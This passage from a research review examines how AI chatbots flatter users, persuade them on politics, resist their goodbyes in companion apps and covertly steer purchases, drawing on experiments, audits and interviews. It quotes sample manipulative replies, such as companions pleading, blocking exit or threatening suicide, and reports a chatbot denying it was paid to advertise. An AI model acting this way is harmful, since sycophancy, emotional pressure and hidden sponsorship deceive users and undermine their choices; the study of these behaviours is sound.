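Fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

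In the most convincing check, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The training procedure itself was therefore not the problem. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect, although it still lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users voiced a false belief.

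Kirk and colleagues used a quite different method, a steering vector, to increase friendliness, and sycophancy rose with it, which independently supports the link between warmth and sycophancy. This may be because people often tell white lies to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing learns the two together. If so, developers might separate them by training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

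All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better. A larger gap in the evidence is that the accuracy tests involved no users, so they don't show whether anyone would have believed what the models wrote.

### Flattering advice about real quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did test the effect on people. They first established that sycophancy was common. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The team also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

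In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A sycophantic version endorsed what they had done, and another version disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and the effects were larger, up to 2.04 points for feeling in the right and 1.45 for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had been sycophantic.

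People rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only echoed their view.

One of the imagined-dispute experiments separated tone from content. Participants read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and either sycophantic or disapproving. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, but whether the reply agreed with them affected both. Warmth may still matter indirectly, since models trained to be warm agree with their users more often.

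However, these experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so flattery may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have made them less sure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group felt surer of their views than the challenged group, but not detectably surer than the neutral group. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

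Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval, which makes flattery seem less likely to create new false beliefs. But someone who already has a false belief still loses a chance to correct it when a friend, human or artificial, doesn't challenge it.

The three-week experiment also had effects that matter for later influence. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and this difference grew over the weeks even though the software kept no memory between sessions. They also expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice and were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate test, 54.6 per cent of 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

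### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

Experiments on political persuasion have much larger samples. They mostly measure opinions about policy, which are not true or false in the way that medical claims are, but researchers have also checked the chatbots' factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

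The average persuasive version moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The team predicted that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The researchers varied several features to find out what caused the effect. Post-training, in the table below, is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. In one version, the team trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to learn which replies changed people's minds, then used it to pick the most promising reply at each turn.

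| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.50 |
| A reward model that picks replies, on two Llama models | +2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

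These figures come from different comparisons, so they cannot be added together. The personalised models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party, but this gave them very little advantage. Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75 per cent among models with the developers' own post-training.

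Deep canvassing, a more personal approach in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to reflect on their own experience, worked less well than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Automatic ratings, checked by humans, classed 81 per cent of all claims as more accurate than not. However, only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the Oxford experiments, the errors had a different source, as a model's attempts to sound kind led to mistakes.

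In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

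Conversations can also change what people do. In the same study, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Among participants who returned after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

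### Does trust make claims easier to believe?

The persuaders in these political experiments were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show how persuasive a trusted companion could be. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. This suggests that a companion would not need much trust to spread a mistake, and that people will probably miss a friendly chatbot's errors too. No one tested the warm models from the Oxford experiments in this way, however.

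Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human considerably more but were no more swayed by the advice. Flattery did, however, have a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. A reputation for neutrality may therefore matter more than affection, but the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

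In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier sessions, some had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and some had neither. Participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful, mainly because they kept talking to it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation made some difference to how they sought advice and shared information. It remains unclear whether this closeness makes false claims more convincing.

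### Persuasion in everyday use

Sceptics argue that the large effects in survey experiments would mostly vanish in ordinary life. Researchers pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot that argues for one side, which most people seldom choose to do. People's opinions of well-known politicians are also harder to change than their views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

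The best test of the sceptics' view is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive chat in the final survey.

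Covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open chat shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But low exposure does not explain everything. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the messages reached, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views shifted no more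 than other people's.

Covert persuasion also had a downside for the operator, because it made people slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, but accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a one-off chat with a stranger cannot test the effects of months of contact, and this experiment only partly addresses that objection. Participants already knew the assistant, but their trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale before the persuasion began. The assistant helped them plan trips and look things up, and did not try to befriend them. Participants who trusted it seemed to shift their views slightly more than those who did not (0.060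 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The two kinds of persuasion differed in more than secrecy. The familiar assistant slipped a median of 54 words about basic income into each conversation, whereas the separate survey chatbot used 212 and made a sustained argument. The researchers measured the open chat's effect straight afterwards, before it could fade. No group heard a full, open argument about basic income from the assistant they had been using for weeks.

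In a smaller test in the same study, researchers paid participants in the third week to discuss social media with the assistant, and some received a version that presented social media favourably. This version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The researchers did not compare it with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result does not show whether familiarity helped.

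Researchers are starting to collect data on repeated persuasion. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations with 770 Italian adults over four rounds, and it includes measures of persuasion taken after each session. Four rounds is still far less contact than a regular user has with a companion app.

The sceptics' point that chances to persuade are rare is also much weaker outside politics. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But a companion's user may discuss her manager, health or marriage every evening, which gives the agent frequent chances to encourage a false belief about one of them.

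## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

At the end of the four-week UK trial, people could say goodbye to their chatbot and it did nothing to stop them, but many commercial companions try to keep users from leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp recorded how six apps replied to farewells in 2025, then tested the same kinds of reply on people. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that manipulative replies were much more common than anyone on the team had expected.

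These experiments used short text chats, so they show little about established bonds and nothing about embodied agents or agents that start conversations. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, fill part of that gap by interviewing young adults who had dated their companions for one month to two years. Some of those companions also sent unprompted messages.

### Why a farewell is useful to an operator

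Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they leave, because they observe the same courtesies as with a person, whereas someone closing a browser tab gives the website no warning. In two of the datasets De Freitas's team examined, 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained an explicit farewell. The Harvard Gazette reports that the share was over half on some apps after longer conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

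Most people find it awkward to walk away from a question, so etiquette makes it harder for the user to leave. De Freitas argues that a company whose app earns more when users stay engaged will be tempted to exploit this. In the podcast episode *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), he adds that the moment is also useful to researchers. The user has made it clear that she wants to go, so they don't have to guess whether she wanted a longer conversation.

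### How six apps replied to 1,200 farewells

The team audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai and Replika, along with Flourish, a wellness app they expected to behave differently. GPT-4o played the user and made small talk for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats could not affect the reply. Two coders sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

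| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (the chatbot will suffer) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
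| Ignoring the farewell | "So… what's your favorite bubble tea flavor?" | 3% |

The bubble tea example comes from *When saying goodbye isn't enough* (2025), an article by msg global, the company where one of the researchers works. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics.

Across the five mainstream apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic, the study's headline rate of 37 per cent. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, which is not one of the five, used no tactics, and including it would lower the overall rate to 31 per cent.

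Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to make money. At the time, the app had no ads and sold no premium extras. Flourish shows that a companion app can accept a goodbye, though one app is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

Some of the replies hardly deserve to be called manipulative. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?", and the audit had no human conversations for comparison. But excluding every reply classed as premature exit would still leave at least 246 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or about one in four.

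The rate of 37 per cent applies to farewells, not to all conversations. A rough calculation shows the difference:

- If 11.5 per cent of conversations contain a farewell and 37 per cent of farewells get a manipulative reply, that is 0.115 × 0.37, or about 4 conversations in 100.
- If 23.2 per cent contain a farewell, it is 0.232 × 0.37, or about 9 in 100.

Someone who talked to a companion once a day would then get such a reply roughly every two or three weeks. This is only an illustration, because the farewell rates come from real users, while the rate of these replies comes from an audit with a simulated user who left after a few minutes. The audit also weighted all apps equally, regardless of how many users they have, and their rates differed more than fourfold. People who have long conversations say goodbye more often, so they may get these replies more often too.

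### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and his colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team built on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a farewell and received one of six replies at random. One was a friendly goodbye, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit. The team left out the rare tactic of ignoring the farewell. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not say so in advance, so nobody stayed for the money.

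The table shows averages after the farewell. The last column comes from the third experiment, in which 1,137 people only read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how much they intended to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |
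| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |

The widely reported 14-fold rise in engagement refers to the number of messages sent. The fear-of-missing-out tactic raised the average from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of 3.37, or 14 to 15 times the original figure. The multiple is large because the original average was close to zero. At that average, at least 77 per cent of people who received an ordinary goodbye must have sent nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people for another 82 seconds and drew out three or four more messages of about five words each.

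Many of those messages were attempts to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply, and in 75 per cent of them the person repeated that they were going. In 43 per cent the person was polite. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

The experiment also didn't compare the manipulative replies with harmless ones that invited an answer. It compared them only with an ordinary goodbye, which closed the conversation. A harmless question, such as whether the person had plans for the evening, might also have produced an extra message or two, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to manipulation and how much to ordinary turn-taking.

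### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply arrived, then checked which feelings linked the type of reply to the amount of extra conversation. Curiosity was a link for the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said she had one more thing to say. Anger was linked to more messages and more words under every tactic, but not to more time, which is consistent with short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment linked any tactic to extra conversation. These findings are correlational, because people can't be randomly assigned to feel curious, but they are evidence against the idea that people stayed for fun.

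The second experiment tested whether the tactic works better after a longer conversation. The 1,160 participants talked to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes, then received either an ordinary goodbye or a fear-of-missing-out reply. The tactic worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment about the same.

So curiosity works without a relationship. But an extra ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't test attachment, and the team used only the tactic least likely to depend on it. "I need you" may sound absurd from a chatbot someone met fifteen minutes ago, but much less so from one she has talked to every night for a year. The researchers suggest that guilt might matter more in longer or more intimate relationships, but nobody has yet tested this with random assignment.

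### The cost to the company

Clingy and threatening replies could drive customers away. People who read them were 24 to 28 points more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye, and more inclined to complain about the app to others. They were also more likely to think that the company was liable and that users should be able to sue.

Fear of missing out had no detectable downside for the company on any of these measures, although it was the most effective tactic in the first experiment. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing it. Participants did rate it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, though they did not hold it against the company. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, adds that curiosity has a weaker pull on people who perceive a manipulative intent. Recognising the tactic therefore offers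 some protection. A company that tested which messages were most profitable would probably drop those that plead with users to stay and keep those that hint at something they would miss.

The experiment measured these drawbacks only as intentions, and they concern an app that no participant had used. A subscriber attached to a companion might take offense at the same message and still renew.

### Sixteen young adults and their companions

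Chen and Hiniker studied 16 people who did have such attachments. They recruited them through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by writing to people who had posted about their companions. Participants came from seven countries and were 18 to 25 during the relationship, except for one who had just turned 26. All gave an interview of about an hour, and 13 then shared extracts from their chat records, so some of the evidence is the companion's actual words.

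The most common pattern was what Chen and Hiniker call manufactured intimacy. Companions often moved the relationship forward without the user suggesting it. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, found a line at the end of an AI-written essay thanking "my human partner". When she asked about it, the AI asked whether she would be willing, and their romance began. A man using ChatGPT had set up a scene with separate bedrooms, but his companion came running in to sleep beside him.

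Companions also invented lives that matched the user's. One told an autistic man that its own family had hated its autism, and he considered the $40 he paid for the app well spent. Another recommended a restaurant to a woman who was travelling alone and said it had eaten there on a business trip. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, though she knew the trip was fiction. Such reactions are a problem for rules that rely on reminding users they are talking to software. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly everyone already knows this and that knowing doesn't change how they respond.

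Chen and Hiniker's category of fostered co-dependency covers companions that asked for care, promised to be always available and followed nearly every answer with another question. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant had to swear each morning that she loved her companion, which never seemed to believe her. Both cases fit sociologist Sherry Turkle's argument, quoted by Karpas, that machines that seem to need care push our "evolutionary buttons" because people are wired to respond to nurturance. However, guilt had no detectable effect after 15 minutes with Jessie.

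Constant questions are harder to judge, because good listeners ask questions too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used about 47,000 turns of real conversation to estimate how different systems respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. That could comfort a grieving user, but it could also keep them talking long after they have said what they needed to.

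The third pattern, violated boundaries, is much harder to defend. Some companions kept steering conversations towards sex after users told them to stop. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. An AI boyfriend "blocked" another woman whenever they argued, and she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. The worst case was a Character.AI companion that told a woman who wanted to break up that it would kill itself if she left. She was frightened, even though she knew it was not a real person, and afterwards she was afraid to try another such relationship.

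Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that the user serves the product's interests rather than her own. Some of these designs predate generative AI, such as a pop-up that tries to shame people for declining an offer. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) offers a broader taxonomy of 37 deceptive patterns that could appear in chatbots. Chen and Hiniker's narrower term is useful because it identifies what these designs exploit, but it can be hard to apply. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday might both please the user and benefit the company.

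The study gives evidence that these things happen and of how they feel, but with only sixteen volunteers it cannot show how common they are. A few had already posted publicly about their companions, and participants chose which extracts to share, guided by prompts about memorable moments.

### What happens when a user cancels

A more recent audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. One researcher worked through each app from a script, and two annotated the recordings of its main features. During the test, the researchers told the companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, a farewell that would cost the company money. Most companions expressed sadness, or tried to re-engage the user and get them to defend the decision. The characters had claimed to feel a connection almost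 from the first message, which gave them a pretext for sounding hurt.

This check was too brief to give a rate comparable to the 37 per cent. The audit mainly shows how much of the pressure lies outside the conversation. Four of the five apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe. Three gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Replika displayed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens. The team recorded 276 deceptive patterns. Some are debatable, and the annotators disagreed about 23, for example over whether a character thanking the user for a purchase counts.

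### Deliberate design, training or role-play?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They inferred this from the companions' behaviour, because neither they nor De Freitas's team had access to the companies' instructions, training data or internal targets. The same behaviour could have three different causes.

Deliberate design is easiest to show in the interface, because someone had to build the daily rewards and decide what to show on the payment page. Some messages also look scripted. The researcher Boine told Scientific American that Replika sent her "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after she downloaded it. By then, no relationship had developed that could have prompted it.

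It is less clear whether companies intend the replies that a language model composes. According to msg global, De Freitas accepts that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay, and an instruction to be affectionate might be enough to make a model imitate them. Training that rewards longer conversations would then strengthen this behaviour without anyone choosing it. Two findings fit this explanation. At least five of Chen and Hiniker's participants had relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, whose makers do not mainly sell companionship. In the 2025 audit, how often apps resisted a goodbye also did not match whether they carried adverts. Chai carried adverts but had the lowest rate of the five mainstream apps, while Replika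 carried none and resisted more than twice as often.

Users may also want some of this drama. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A calm goodbye from a brooding vampire would disappoint users who chose him for his brooding. Linky offers a "Yandere" category, a label for possessive, obsessive and sometimes violent lovers. The companion that threatened suicide was also made by a user, who based him on a mentally ill man in a novel. But the woman had not read the novel, and had chosen him because he seemed like a gentleman.

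Role-play cannot easily explain Replika's 31 per cent rate, because the simulated user there made small talk with a single companion and had not chosen a jealous character. It also does not explain why companions carried on after the user told them to stop. Someone can enjoy a possessive character and still want the app to let her leave, and an operator could allow both by having the software drop the character when she says she is going.

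On the available evidence, the interface features are deliberate, while the farewell replies probably come from a mixture of training, instructions and the characters that users create. Intent matters less on Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, under which an operator who doesn't care how its influence works is already manipulating people. It also matters less once a company has read an audit of its own app and changed nothing, because the company can no longer say that it didn't know.

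Rauh and colleagues avoid the question by defining deceptive patterns to include designs that deceive "regardless of designer intent". Design advice can also avoid it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that an AI not express jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when a user disengages. This advice would also cover talking toys that object when a child leaves, and it resembles the legal duties to allow an easy exit that some lawmakers favour. An outsider can check whether an app complies by sending it a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies.

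## Chatbots that steer purchases

An operator gains a few more messages when its companion chatbot delays a user's goodbye, but it could earn a commission if the chatbot recommends a product such as a sleep course. Purchases also measure influence more reliably than opinions do, because researchers can count what people choose instead of asking what they think.

Several teams have built chatbots that try to sell products. Participants talked to a chatbot by text in a single session that the researchers had arranged. The chatbots had no body, did not start the conversation and had not bonded with participants, so these experiments show how well a chatbot can sell to people who have no relationship with it.

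### A bookshop with sponsors drawn by lot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles averaging $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and displayed its suggestions in a swipeable row.

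The software chose which books to mark as sponsored at random. It marked one of the five books returned each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, and two in every ten on the search page. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and people unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

The search page put sponsored books at the top, as online shops do. A neutral chatbot also showed them first but used each book's original description. A persuasive chatbot was told to talk people into choosing them. In a second experiment a few weeks later, one persuasive chatbot showed a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books, and the researchers warned participants about the promotion in advance. Another was told to hide what it was doing.

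Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the average share of these guesses that were right, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 | 3.6% |
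| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 | 17.9% |
| Persuasive, with label and warning | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4 | 35.1% |
| Persuasive, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ detectably in how well they did so. Hiding the attempt roughly halved both the chatbot's effect, measured from the 20 per cent baseline, and the detection score.

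Under Moti Gorin's account, these recommendations would probably count as manipulation, because the book was chosen at random, without regard to the reader's reasons. The chatbot came up with reasons to recommend it afterwards, often by linking it to tastes the reader had mentioned.

Most participants cared little about the choice, however. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, only 30 to 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbots created real conviction, since people who chose promoted books valued them as much as others valued their own choices. But someone who would swap a seven-dollar book for a dollar probably doesn't care much which book it is, and such a choice is easy to influence.

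The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let people choose again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive versions and 3.2 in the neutral chat. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

### Why an advertisement inside an answer is harder to separate

An advertisement beside search results has its own space on the page, so people can skip it, block it with software or learn where to expect it, although many still fail to recognise it. In a conversation, the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them, so there is no separate advertisement to skip. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) adds that a chatbot, unlike fixed text, can respond to a buyer's particular questions and concerns.

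In the bookshop transcripts, the persuasive chatbot promoted sponsored books through the way it described them, and it rarely invented facts. It used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and it linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. It attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.

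These last two tactics, which both made the alternatives look worse, were the most strongly correlated with what people chose. The experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic, so it can't show that the tactics caused those choices. But the correlation helps explain why a label might fail. A "Sponsored" tag marks the book the chatbot praised, but not the lukewarm descriptions of the other four. To spot those, a customer would need to know how the chatbot would have described the same books without a sponsor. An auditor with access to the system could make that comparison, but a customer usually can't.

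### Labels that people miss or ignore

The label and warning in the bookshop lowered the selection rate for sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against labels, because the paper's standard errors imply an interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A useful effect therefore remains possible. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Even with both a warning and a label, more than half of people chose a sponsored book.

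A smaller study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested advertisements written into a chatbot's replies. In it, 179 people spent about half an hour using the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, and its replies contained no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Software inferred each person's interests and personality from the chat, picked a product to suit the topic and prompted the model to work it into the reply. One cover letter drafted for a teacher included the claim that she made classroom materials with the design tool Canva.

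About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the small "Sponsored" link under the replies, and only four clicked on it. Around 18 asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the explanation and the controls in the conversation, where people already look for them, but this would work only if the chatbot answered truthfully.

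In one study, people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. The study had about 30 people in each group, so it could detect only large differences. It also measured what people thought of the chatbot and its products, not what they bought. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) says the advertisements influenced people's product choices, but this claim is based mainly on participants' own accounts.

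Neither study shows whether disclosure helps when the promoted product is plainly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with two providers of the same virtual index fund. One charged a higher commission on each purchase, β, and the other took a larger share of the final value, α. Someone who invests x in each period gets back

(x − β)(1 − α) × G

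where G depends on how the index moves and is the same for both providers. The provider with the larger value of (x − β)(1 − α) therefore pays more whatever the market does. Take invented figures for an investor who puts in 100. With a commission of 1 and a fee of 6 per cent, the multiplier is 99 × 0.94, or 93.1. With a commission of 4 and a fee of 2 per cent, it is 96 × 0.98, or 94.1. The second provider is better, but few people would see that at a glance.

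A chatbot told to promote the better provider raised the share of people choosing that provider by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When told to promote the worse provider, it lowered that share by 29.3 points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as the bank's chatbot and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. Human amateurs working for a commission also misled people, but the bank's chatbot lowered the share choosing the better provider by 13.6 points more than they did.

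Steering therefore works both when people hardly care about a choice and when they need help comparing options, which is when they are likely to ask for it.

### Spending more while trusting less

An experiment with real purchases complicates the view that companion chatbots should be very good at selling. That view follows from Salvi and colleagues' description of trust as "the channel through which influence operates".

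Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, randomly assigned shoppers to an ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT customised to steer them towards more expensive products. According to Zac and Gal's later summary, each of the 265 participants had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and kept whatever was left. Chatbot users spent more than people who searched, and the increase was largest with the customised version, at over a euro on average. The products chatbot users bought had no better customer ratings. Chatbot users also reported lower trust and found the task harder than people who searched.

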